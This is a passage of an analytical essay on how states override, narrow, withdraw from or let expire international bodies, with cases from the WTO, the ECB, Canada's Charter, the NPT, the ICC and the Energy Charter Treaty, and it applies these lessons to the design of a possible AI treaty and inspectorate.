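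A year later the users' committee tried to reject a bylaw amendment that would allow such delays. Its chair argued in *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (Zuck, 2026) that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way". The committee filed its petition on 1 June 2026, and the challenge ended on 9 June without a second supporter (Empowered Community Administration, *Rejection Process Termination Notice*, 2026). The address registries had asked their users for comments and received none in favour (Number Resource Organization, *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community*, 2026).

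These failures do not prove that the powers are useless. A board may drop a bad idea because it expects a challenge, and the public record would not show that. The community must also approve changes to ICANN's most protected bylaws, and did so in 2023 and July 2026. BTW Media defends the high final thresholds, which make it hard for one interest to seize control, but criticises the requirement for a second supporter before any public forum. That criticism is persuasive because a forum decides nothing and might win over undecided groups.

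### Security exceptions that a state judges for itself

A state can use a national override without the support of other states. The main WTO treaty on goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. Some governments, above all the United States, read these words as self-judging, meaning that a tribunal cannot review the state's decision.

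A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, when Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. It held that a state may judge what is necessary, but that a panel can check whether an emergency exists. The state must also name the security interest at stake, and the measure must be plausibly linked to it. Russia met these conditions and won.

Later governments had less success. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no link between Saudi security and its failure to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating Qatari sports channels. In 2022 another panel found that a global steel surplus was not an emergency that could justify American tariffs. The United States appealed to a WTO court that no longer had any judges, so the ruling never took effect.

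The International Court of Justice has set similar limits. In 2008 it considered a treaty that let France refuse to hand over a judicial file if it thought doing so would harm its security or other essential interests. The court said France had to use that discretion in good faith, and found that France had broken a duty to give reasons.

A government could use this kind of exception to escape much AI regulation. When China challenged American export controls on advanced chips at the WTO in December 2022, the United States replied that the organisation was not the place to discuss national security. The tests from 2019 would not stop a state that sincerely regards AI as a military technology from using the exception. They would stop a government that cited security to protect a chatbot company from a labelling rule, but only if the treaty had a tribunal with judges in place to apply them.

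### The German ruling on the European Central Bank

A national court can also set aside an international decision even if the treaty gives it no such power. From 2015 the European Central Bank bought more than two trillion euros of government bonds, mostly through the euro countries' national central banks. The European Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2018. On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled by seven votes to one that both the bank and the European court had exceeded the powers Germany had given them. The German court said the bank had not shown that the benefits of the purchases were in proportion to their economic side effects, and called the European court's reasoning incomprehensible.

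The judges gave the European Central Bank three months to show that the programme was proportionate. If it failed, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part. The ruling applied only in Germany, but the Bundesbank made about a quarter of the purchases, so its exit would have damaged the programme everywhere. An override by one country can affect all members if that country is large enough.

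Neither side pushed the conflict to the end. The European Central Bank released documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid a repetition. The ruling led to a better explanation of the policy but did not change it. It also set an example for Poland, where in October 2021 the Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had filled with its own appointees, held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution.

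Supporters of such rulings say a body should not be the only judge of its own powers. But if 27 national courts can each judge the EU's powers, EU law may mean something different in every country. An AI body would run into this problem sooner than most, because its mandate would depend on technical terms that national judges could easily read differently.

### Section 33 of the Canadian Charter

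Canada's constitution has a domestic override with unusually clear terms. Under section 33 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the federal parliament or a provincial legislature can declare by an ordinary majority that a law applies despite certain rights, such as religious freedom and equality. Neither can override other rights, including the right to vote. A declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, and an election normally falls within that time.

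Quebec used the clause for a 2019 law, Bill 21, which bans some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and has renewed the declaration once. In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges held on 27 November that this use was valid. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) explains that a legislature can use the clause before a court has ruled against its law and without showing a pressing reason. The court did find that applying the law's face-covering rules to members of the legislature violated democratic rights, which section 33 does not cover.

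The ruling left some doubt about whether a court may still declare that a protected law violates the Charter without striking it down. CBA National reported a four-to-three majority in favour. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, is less sure, because only three judges made such a declaration and the judgment lists them as dissenting in part. The fourth, Sheilah Martin, did not need to decide the point because she would have struck the law down on another ground. Nine judges are due to hear a Saskatchewan case on this question in March 2027.

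Section 33 of Canada's Charter relies on voters to punish its misuse, and a court declaration would let voters know the court's view of the law before the next renewal. An AI treaty could copy this model by letting a national parliament set aside a rule for five years, while listing the rules that no parliament may set aside, such as limits on dangerous training.

### Taking powers back without leaving

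An override deals with only one decision. Members that object to the body's power to make such decisions can openly try to take it back by amending the treaty, but this tends to be slow. In 2013, governments that thought the European Court of Human Rights interfered too much agreed to add a line to the preamble of its convention stressing that protecting rights is primarily each state's task. All 47 parties had to ratify the change, which entered into force in August 2021.

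Amendment would be even harder under a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. A third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and a single negative vote defeats it. A majority of the Executive Council of the agency created by the treaty can change definitions and methods, so members could loosen some rules without an amendment. But abolishing the agency's inspections would require one, so a single party could keep them in place for all.

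Members can narrow a mandate more quickly if their leaders are united. In 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community ruled for white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and in 2010 the region's leaders suspended the tribunal instead of enforcing its judgment. In 2014 they signed a new protocol that would let it hear only disputes between states. South Africa's Constitutional Court later held that the country's president had acted unlawfully by taking part, and ordered him to withdraw his signature.

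A member can withhold money from an international body without the agreement of others. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the peacekeeping force that the UN General Assembly had created during the Suez crisis, arguing that only the Security Council could create one. It also refused to pay for a later force in the Congo, as did France. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that these were proper UN expenses. Under the UN Charter, a member that owes two years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. Because other members feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN, they held almost the whole 1964 session without a formal vote and then gave up trying to apply the penalty.

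### How one member closed the Appellate Body

The United States found the most effective method at the WTO, which was to block the appointment of judges. Appeals against panel rulings used to go to the Appellate Body, a court of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so a single member can block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges were creating obligations that no member had accepted, and from 2017 it refused to agree to any new appointment. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal.

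This also disabled reverse consensus. A losing party can still appeal, and the members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. Since nobody can hear the appeal, the loser can again block the ruling, as losers could before 1995. On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again and pointed to 56 examples of the judges exceeding their powers between 2000 and 2019, the WTO reports. Some members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but this does not bind the rest.

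The United States had few lawful ways to correct the judges. A binding interpretation of the treaty needed the support of three quarters of the members, and any change to the dispute rules needed consensus, but a single member could block appointments. This explains the tactic but doesn't excuse it, because the United States objected to particular rulings and the blockade removed appeals for every member. If a treaty makes it very hard to take power back openly, an unhappy member will probably look for a routine decision that it can block.

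States can make it harder for one government to keep a body's posts empty. Judges of the International Court of Justice stay in office until their successors take over, and UN members elect them by majority, so one government cannot leave the court without judges. An AI inspectorate could fill its posts in the same way.

### Is authority legitimate only if members can reclaim it?

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people who entrust power to a legislature keep the right to remove the legislature if it betrays their trust. Applied to international bodies, the argument is that their authority comes only from the states that grant it. On this view, if states could never take that authority back, consenting once would leave them permanently ruled by someone else.

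The argument leaves open who must be able to reclaim the power. It cannot be any single member acting for all, because one government has denied a working WTO Appellate Body to the 132 that have asked for one, and those governments consented to the court too. The members together have a much better claim, since the power came from all of them.

It is also unclear which powers members must be able to take back. Two companies that take a dispute to an arbitrator give the arbitrator real authority, and the arbitration would be worthless if either could cancel that authority when it saw it was about to lose. They remain free to choose a different arbitrator next time. An AI inspectorate needs the same protection once a case has begun. So legitimacy seems to require that members can end or change the inspectorate's general mandate for the future, even if they cannot escape a particular finding.

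Supporters of a strict AI treaty can object even to this weaker requirement. They want limits on dangerous training to outlast a period of complacency, and a majority that can repeal the limits may do so just before they are needed. Constitutions protect some rights from ordinary majorities for a similar reason. This concern justifies a high threshold for repeal, perhaps three quarters of the parties in two separate votes a year apart. It is a weaker argument for requiring unanimity, because a single state that benefits from a mistake could then block its correction, even if nearly everyone else recognises the mistake.

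Southern African governments appeared united when they took back their regional tribunal's power, but the people who lost most were farmers and other residents who could no longer sue their governments. If authority over people requires their continuing consent, a vote by their leaders does not necessarily provide it.

### Chips, model weights and staff

A body's legal authority is easier to take back than its practical capabilities. ICANN's bylaws include a procedure for transferring management of the internet's root zone, the master list of top-level domains, to another operator. The list is a small public file, so a successor could start work with a copy. A body that trained or held advanced AI systems would be much harder to replace.

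Suppose the sixty states jointly own 300,000 AI chips in three large data centres. An equal share is 5,000 chips, but 5,000 chips in a warehouse are worth much less to a member than access to a working cluster, and newer chips will outperform them within a few years. The countries that host the data centres could also keep the chips. A 1946 American report, on which Baruch based his plan, proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries so that no state could gain a monopoly by seizing the plants on its own soil. Putting the three data centres in rival countries would give some of the same protection.

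Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, present the opposite problem, because anyone who has them can copy them. Members could vote to delete the weights, but they could not be sure that every copy was gone. If each member took a copy instead, sixty governments would have a system that may have been too dangerous for any of them to build alone.

Cryptography could help if the members prepared for this before training began. The body could encrypt the weights and divide the key into 60 shares, one for each member, so that any 40 members could decrypt the weights. Any 21 members could then block decryption by withholding their shares. But once the weights are running on a machine, its operators may be able to copy them unencrypted. The members would also need secure hardware that stopped working unless they renewed their permission, say every month, and they would have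 to trust whoever built it.

Members cannot reclaim staff, who can resign and go wherever they like. If most of the world's experts in detecting secret training runs worked for the inspectorate, its members could vote to dismiss them but might have nobody else able to do the job. Long before any such vote, governments without their own experts would struggle to tell whether the inspectors were right about a data centre, and so whether there was any reason to override them.

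## Withdrawal from a treaty or organisation

A government that cannot override a decision, or persuade the other members to narrow a body's mandate, can leave without their help. A state that withdraws lawfully escapes future duties under the treaty but loses its seat and vote, whereas one that stops complying without withdrawing keeps both but is in breach.

### When a state may leave

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for withdrawal. Under Article 54, a state can leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. A withdrawal that ignores the treaty's conditions has no legal effect (Helfer, 2012, *Terminating Treaties*), so the state remains a party.

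Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no rule on withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that has such a right must give at least twelve months' notice.

This wording was a compromise within the International Law Commission. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed presuming that a silent treaty was permanent, with some exceptions. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock instead proposed listing the kinds of treaty that states could leave (trade treaties, alliances, technical cooperation treaties and the founding treaties of organisations) and those they could not (boundary, peace and disarmament treaties). The final text has no lists and does not explain what "nature" means. Lawyers could describe a silent treaty on AI as technical cooperation or as disarmament, with opposite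 results.

In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The committee that monitors the treaty concluded that no party could leave, because the drafters had put exit clauses in related treaties but not in this one, and because the rights belonged to the people living in the country, whatever their government did. The UN Secretary-General applied Article 54 and also concluded that North Korea could not leave, because the other parties had not all consented. North Korea submitted an overdue report to the committee in 2000, which suggests that it accepted that it was still bound.

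Organisations have been more lenient with members that left when the treaty had no exit clause. The Soviet Union and its allies left WHO around 1950, and Indonesia left the UN in 1965. When these states returned, the organisations treated their absence as a pause in participation and collected part of the missed dues.

A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, or use the rule to escape a boundary treaty. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that the end of communism and new environmental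 knowledge had released it from a 1977 treaty to build dams on the Danube. Fast progress in AI would be a weak ground because governments already expect it, which is why they want AI treaties.

Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from future performance but does not cancel existing rights, debts or liabilities. The state remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left, including during the notice period. It also remains bound by customary international law, so a state that left the Genocide Convention would still be forbidden to commit genocide. A state can revoke its notice until the withdrawal takes effect.

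### What a withdrawal clause contains

Some withdrawal clauses set a waiting period during which a party cannot give notice. NATO members could not leave during the alliance's first twenty years. Many international labour conventions let states give notice only during a one-year window every ten years, and a state that misses it is bound for another decade.

The Paris Agreement on climate change has a three-year waiting period before a party can give notice of withdrawal. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not give notice until 4 November 2019, and its withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020. It rejoined 107 days later under his successor. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, points to a clause under which a party that leaves the 1992 climate convention also leaves the Paris Agreement. The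 convention's own waiting period had ended long before, so the United States could have left both sooner, with a year's notice.

The notice period, usually six or twelve months, gives the other parties time to negotiate or prepare. Most withdrawal clauses do not require reasons, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms treaties often require reasons, but under a supreme-interests clause the withdrawing state decides whether its reasons are good enough.

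Some treaties also restrict withdrawal during war. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state that gives notice while it is fighting cannot leave until peace has been concluded and its prisoners have gone home. The table compares the clauses in eight other treaties.

| Treaty | Earliest notice | Time from notice to exit | Reasons | If the state is at war | What the clause keeps in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
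| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | Any time | Three months | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | No rule | Nothing specified |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article XV | Any time | Six months | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | No rule | Nothing specified |
| Ottawa mine-ban treaty, Article 20 | Any time | Six months | A full explanation | If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict ends | Duties under other international law |
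| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Article 17 | Any time | Twelve months | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | If it is in an armed conflict when the twelve months end, it stays bound until it no longer is | Nothing specified |
| Paris Agreement, Article 28 | Three years after entry into force for that party | One year, or later if the notice says so | None | No rule | Nothing specified |
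| Treaty on European Union, Article 50 | Any time | Until a withdrawal agreement takes effect; without one, two years, unless all agree to extend | None | No rule | Whatever the withdrawal agreement provides |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, Article 127 | Any time | One year, or later if the notice says so | None | No rule | Debts, cooperation in proceedings already begun, and matters already before the court |
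| Energy Charter Treaty, Article 47 | Five years after entry into force for that party | One year, or later if the notice says so | None | No rule | Protection of existing investments for twenty years |

A withdrawal clause may not cover what a departing state owes, which can be the most important question when it leaves. The EU's Article 50 does not mention money, but Britain agreed to pay its share of commitments the EU had made while Britain was a member, which the British government first estimated at £35–39 billion. WAICO's Article 17 does at least cover unpaid debts.

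### North Korea and the last day of notice

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in 1985. On 12 March 1993 it gave three months' notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect two suspect sites. On 11 June, a day before the notice period ended, it "suspended" the withdrawal after talks with the United States. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, since only one day of notice remained.

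One objection is that a state can revoke a notice of withdrawal but cannot set it aside and use it ten years later. On this view the 1993 notice had lapsed, and North Korea could not have left before 10 April 2003. It would also have had to send all the parties a new statement of the events that endangered it. If North Korea could still use the old notice, the other parties would have had one day to respond instead of three months.

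The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea has validly withdrawn. At their meeting in spring 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody would have to decide whether to put it on the table. The UN's treaty records note that the parties hold divergent views, so the position is less clear than Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which says that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The Security Council did demand that North Korea retract its announcement, but only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

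Parties must send notice to the Security Council so that it can deal with a dangerous withdrawal before it takes effect. In early 2003 the Council's members could not agree on any response to North Korea's withdrawal. In 2009 the Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. This matches Article 70, but it does not restore inspections. North Korea had expelled inspectors in December 2002, and its inspection agreement applied only while it was a party to the treaty.

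The dispute over dates probably made little practical difference, because North Korea could have given valid notice and left three months later. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, an article published by the European Society of International Law, argues that Iran has little to lose by withdrawing if it sees few benefits in membership.

### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

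The United States followed the procedure exactly when it left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither country could expect to strike first and block the other's retaliation. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice. In its statement of extraordinary events, the United States said that several states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles.

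These events were real but had been building up for years, and American officials had wanted missile defences since long before 2001. The treaty let the withdrawing state decide what counted as an "extraordinary event", so Russia had no legal way to contest the decision, though a court might have questioned whether a gradual trend qualified. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security.

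Because the treaty had only two parties, the withdrawal ended it for both on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to reduce nuclear warheads, and the day after that the United States began work on a missile defence site in Alaska. The notice period had not led the United States to reconsider, but it had given the two governments time to conclude a looser treaty on warheads, which they signed in May.

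### Five states leave the mine-ban treaty

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines and requires parties to destroy their stocks. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal took effect six months after notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

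The rule on armed conflict partly explains why the five states left when they did, and some might have waited without it. The drafters wanted to prevent a state from leaving when it would be most tempted to use mines. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace, perhaps years before it would need the weapons.

Ukraine was in the position the others wanted to avoid. If it had given notice of withdrawal, it would have remained bound until the war ended. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the operation of the Ottawa treaty. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and several other parties objected. If suspension were lawful, a party at war could escape the treaty more quickly than a party at peace, which is the opposite of what the withdrawal clause provides.

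The five states are still bound by an older protocol that restricts how armies may use mines and requires them to keep records of minefields. Withdrawal also did not restore what the states had given up. Finland had destroyed about a million mines under the treaty and would have to make or buy new ones.

### The Philippines and the International Criminal Court

President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines ran a campaign against drugs in which police and vigilantes killed thousands of people. In February 2018 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court opened a preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation. Duterte's government gave notice of withdrawal from the court five weeks later, and the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019.

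The court's judges authorised a formal investigation in September 2021, two and a half years after the exit. They limited it to acts committed between 1 November 2011, when the Philippines joined, and 16 March 2019, its last full day as a party. On 11 March 2025 the Philippine police arrested Duterte in Manila and put him on a plane to The Hague.

His lawyers argued that the court had lost its jurisdiction. Article 127 lets the court continue with any matter "already under consideration by the Court" when a withdrawal takes effect, but they said a prosecutor's preliminary examination did not count because no judge had yet considered the case. That question did not arise for Burundi, because judges authorised an investigation there two days before its withdrawal took effect in October 2017.

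In October 2025 the pre-trial judges ruled against Duterte, holding that the preliminary examination had kept the matter before the court. The opposite reading would let a government escape prosecution by leaving as soon as it heard of an examination, since the one-year notice period is often too short for a prosecutor to finish one. But the judges' reading can leave a former party exposed for a long time, because an examination has no deadline.

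The surviving jurisdiction had little effect while Duterte's government refused to cooperate. It led to an arrest only after his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, had fallen out with the Duterte family. A survival rule preserves a legal claim, but there may never be anyone willing to enforce it.

### Twenty years under the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in 1994, lets foreign energy investors claim compensation from governments through arbitration. If a state withdraws, the treaty protects investments made before its exit for another twenty years but does not cover new ones. The United Kingdom left on 27 April 2025, so an investor from another member country who built a British wind farm in 2024 can rely on the treaty until April 2045.

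Italy left on 1 January 2016. Later that month it refused a British company, Rockhopper, permission to produce oil off its Adriatic coast. Rockhopper had invested before Italy left, and it brought a claim after the refusal. In 2022 arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. Another panel annulled the award in 2025, for reasons unrelated to the survival clause.

Lawyers and political scientists often call this kind of rule a "sunset clause", as Wu (2024) does in a study of 473 investment treaties. The name is misleading because a survival clause prolongs obligations, whereas a sunset clause ends them. A minister who heard that the Energy Charter Treaty had a twenty-year sunset clause could easily think that the treaty would expire after twenty years. The treaty has no expiry date, and the twenty years begin only when a state withdraws.

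There is a good case for survival clauses when an investment is hard to move. Few people would build a power station if the government could cancel their protection with a year's notice. But the clause also lets one government bind its successors for twenty years after voters have rejected the policy. *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025) examines why investment treaties vary so much in how long a state remains bound after deciding to leave.

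Long survival periods may not deter withdrawal. Wu found that governments with better scores on international country rankings were more likely to end a treaty unilaterally when the survival period was long. One explanation is that a country with a good reputation loses little by protecting investors after the treaty ends, since they expect it to treat them well anyway.

EU states that have left the Energy Charter Treaty have agreed that the survival clause does not apply to claims by EU investors against EU states. This uses Article 54, under which states can change their obligations by consent. The agreement cannot remove the rights of investors from countries outside it, such as Japan, and arbitrators may disagree about whether it works even within the EU.

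### How often states withdraw

Using records from the UN and other organisations, Helfer counted 1,546 denunciations and withdrawals from treaties from 1945 to 2004, against about 32,000 ratifications. Only 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties (3.5 per cent) had lost a party, so most departures came from a small group of treaties. The rate of exit was steady or fell slightly over the period.

The total includes many routine withdrawals. Some labour and shipping conventions require a state to denounce the old version when it ratifies a new one, and governments sometimes withdraw from treaties that nobody uses. But Helfer left out notices that states later revoked and threats that never became notices. His total is therefore a poor measure of how often governments use exit to express dissent.

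von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, studied organisations instead. They searched news archives for exits from 534 organisations with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three members, and checked other records. They found 488 exits since 1914, including cases in which the organisation had suspended a member. Voluntary withdrawals numbered 387 by 2022, or between three and four a year, and were not becoming more common. Because the search began with news reports, it may have missed quiet departures from minor bodies, especially in earlier decades.

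About half of the states that withdrew later returned. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawal is usually a way to bargain after other methods have failed. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets what postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. The United States won better rates, particularly for parcels from China, and revoked the notice before it took effect.

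States were most likely to leave when their preferences had drifted away from other members' or when they were losing power relative to others. A declining state expects to have less leverage later, so it has reason to threaten to leave now. Populist or nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave. These statistical associations do not explain any single departure.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) provides the main data on the design of exit clauses. It uses a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty series, which avoids the usual bias towards famous treaties. Sixty per cent of the agreements had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the sampled agreements were bilateral, so the figures may not hold for treaties with many parties.

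Koremenos later found that notice periods tend to be longer when each party would gain by cheating while the others complied. Long notice protects the other parties against a sudden defection. Koremenos also found that waiting periods tend to be longer when the danger is that a government will break its own earlier promise. A waiting period holds a state to its commitment when it first changes its mind. Finke, who studied how an agreement to limit AI might end, calculates that four months' notice would be at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in the 2010 study. Most of those agreements therefore require longer notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months is short even though the treaty covers nuclear weapons.

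### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave both the Paris Agreement and WHO. The waiting period for the Paris Agreement had long passed, so this time the exit took only a year, ending on 27 January 2026. In February 2025 he ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025).

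The US departure from WHO was legally unusual because WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues in full for the organisation's current financial year. The other members accepted this. The latest notice period ended on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million in US dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid.

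If payment was a condition of leaving, the United States had not met it and was arguably still a member. If the money was only a debt, the United States had left but still owed it. The second reading fits Article 70 better, though the first is closer to the 1948 wording. Neither gives WHO a practical way to collect. Trump had also given notice in 2020, but Joe Biden revoked it before the one-year notice period ended, so the status of the debt did not become an issue then.

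On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 more international bodies. The list is long partly because it mixes very different kinds of arrangement. About half are UN bodies, many of which a country cannot leave while it remains in the UN, so "withdrawal" from these means that American officials stop attending or paying. The list also includes the 1992 climate convention, a treaty with its own one-year notice period. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and only a handful are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization.

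The United States is also due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026, for the third time. It left in the 1980s and returned in 2003, then left in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly to keep China from shaping global standards in its absence. This history makes a permanent break less likely, but the next return will be worth less to the other members, who have to budget around American membership.

Sixty-six withdrawal orders in one day are unprecedented. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawals are not increasing, but their count ends in 2022 and so cannot show whether 2025 and 2026 mark a change. Past withdrawals have also come in clusters, usually during geopolitical turmoil or after political change in one country. Most organisations survive a withdrawal, but they are more likely to collapse when a founding member leaves.

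### Do exit rights make states readier to join?

In theory, a right to leave works like insurance. Suppose a government thinks an agreement will probably bring it benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but sees a 30 per cent chance that it will lose 30 a year instead. If it can never leave, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, and it stays out. If it can give notice as soon as things go wrong and leave a year later, it loses only 30 in the bad case. The expected value is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30 = 61, and it joins. A right to leave might also persuade a government to accept a stricter agreement.

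But the other parties can leave too. If that makes the agreement so fragile that the good case is worth only 10 instead of 100, the expected value falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the government again stays out, even though it would be free to leave at any time. In theory, then, some right of exit encourages governments to join, but too easy an exit may not. A long notice period is a compromise, since it lets governments leave a bad agreement but prevents sudden departures.

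Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested part of this prediction. They recorded the withdrawal notice periods of 619 environmental agreements and modelled which states signed which agreements between 2004 and 2014. Agreements requiring more than twelve months' notice had over ten times the odds of attracting another signature as those requiring exactly twelve months. Their estimates imply that, compared with the same twelve-month group, the odds were about a sixth as high for agreements with shorter notice and a little over half as high for agreements with no stated notice period.

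This apparently strong support for long notice periods is fragile. When Peacock and colleagues ran the model on the years 1994 to 2004, long notice was associated with fewer signatures rather than more. Only about 2 per cent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, required more than a year's notice, so a few popular treaties could account for the whole effect. Negotiators also choose a notice period to suit the subject and the likely members, and a statistical model can only partly separate the effect of the clause from the effects of those factors.

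The study also found that states preferred notice periods they had accepted before. A state's odds of signing a new agreement were roughly twice as high if it had signed four earlier agreements with the same notice period rather than one. Government lawyers may trust a familiar clause, or may not want to admit that the old one was a mistake. Either would mean that states accept some notice periods out of habit, even when the choice looks like careful insurance.

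The study also found that states were less likely to sign agreements that delegated more authority to an institution or allowed sanctions. They were more likely to sign if they could make reservations, claim exceptions or change the agreement later. Flexibility within an agreement may therefore attract signatures, as a right to leave does, but the study did not test whether one can replace the other.

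Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, offers a different explanation for why states accept easy exit, relating it to bargaining with rising powers. He argues that multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to be easy to leave. If he is right, easy exit may produce a weak agreement at first, which states can later make stricter through renegotiation.

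There is much less evidence that exit rights lead states to accept deeper commitments. A direct test would compare negotiations that differed only in their exit clause, and no such pairs exist. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with more authority or tougher enforcement. This suggests that giving an AI body strong powers might not drive members out, but the states that most dislike strong enforcement may never have joined such organisations.

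European integration is a difficult case for the theory. The European Community and then the EU had no exit clause for half a century, until Article 50 took effect in December 2009. In that time, members built a single market and gave their common court great power, and many adopted a common currency. Peacock and colleagues cite research showing that countries preparing to join in 2004, supported by Britain and Denmark, had wanted the clause as protection against future policies they might dislike. Yet they joined more than five years before it took effect.

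## Mandates that expire

A state that objects to an international body can sometimes wait for the body's authority to expire. If there is a sunset clause, a dissenting member can keep its seat and vote until the end date and then refuse to renew. Whether its refusal is enough to end the body's authority depends on what is expiring and how many members must agree to renew it.

### What can expire

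When a treaty expires, its obligations end, and so does any organisation that exists only under that treaty. If only a body's mandate expires, the body has to stop work but the treaty it operates under stays in force. For example, if the Security Council does not renew a peacekeeping mission, the troops go home but the UN Charter still binds member states.

A single measure can also expire while the body that adopted it continues. Most of the European Union's economic sanctions on Russia lapse after six months unless all 27 governments renew them, and in Canada a legislature's override of Charter rights lapses after five years. An office-holder's fixed term applies only to that person. The first members of the UN's AI panel finish their terms in February 2029, but the panel has no end date.

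A review date does much less than any of these. It only commits the parties to discuss a treaty at a certain time, and if they agree on nothing, the treaty continues. The UN Charter put a proposal for a conference to review it on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955. The Assembly decided that year to hold one "at an appropriate time" and still has not done so. Accepting a review date instead of a sunset clause shifts the burden of finding enough votes from governments that want to keep the treaty to those that want to change it.

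### Who controls the renewal

Suppose ten states have set up an AI inspectorate and its first mandate is about to end. All ten vote, and none abstains.

| Renewal rule | Votes needed to keep the inspectorate | Votes needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses unless all agree to renew it | 10 | 1 |
| It lapses unless two-thirds renew it | 7 | 4 |
| It lapses unless a majority renews it | 6 | 5 |
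| It continues unless a majority ends it | 5 | 6 |
| It continues unless two-thirds end it | 4 | 7 |
| It continues unless all agree to end it | 1 | 10 |

If renewal requires consensus, any one of the ten members can close the inspectorate by refusing to renew it. If the inspectorate instead continues unless two-thirds vote to end it, any four members can keep it open.

The default, meaning what happens if the members fail to decide, matters most when they are divided. Suppose five of the ten support the inspectorate. It closes if renewal requires a two-thirds majority, but stays open if closure requires one. The same is true with four or six supporters. The choice of default may therefore matter more than whether the threshold is 60 or 67 per cent.

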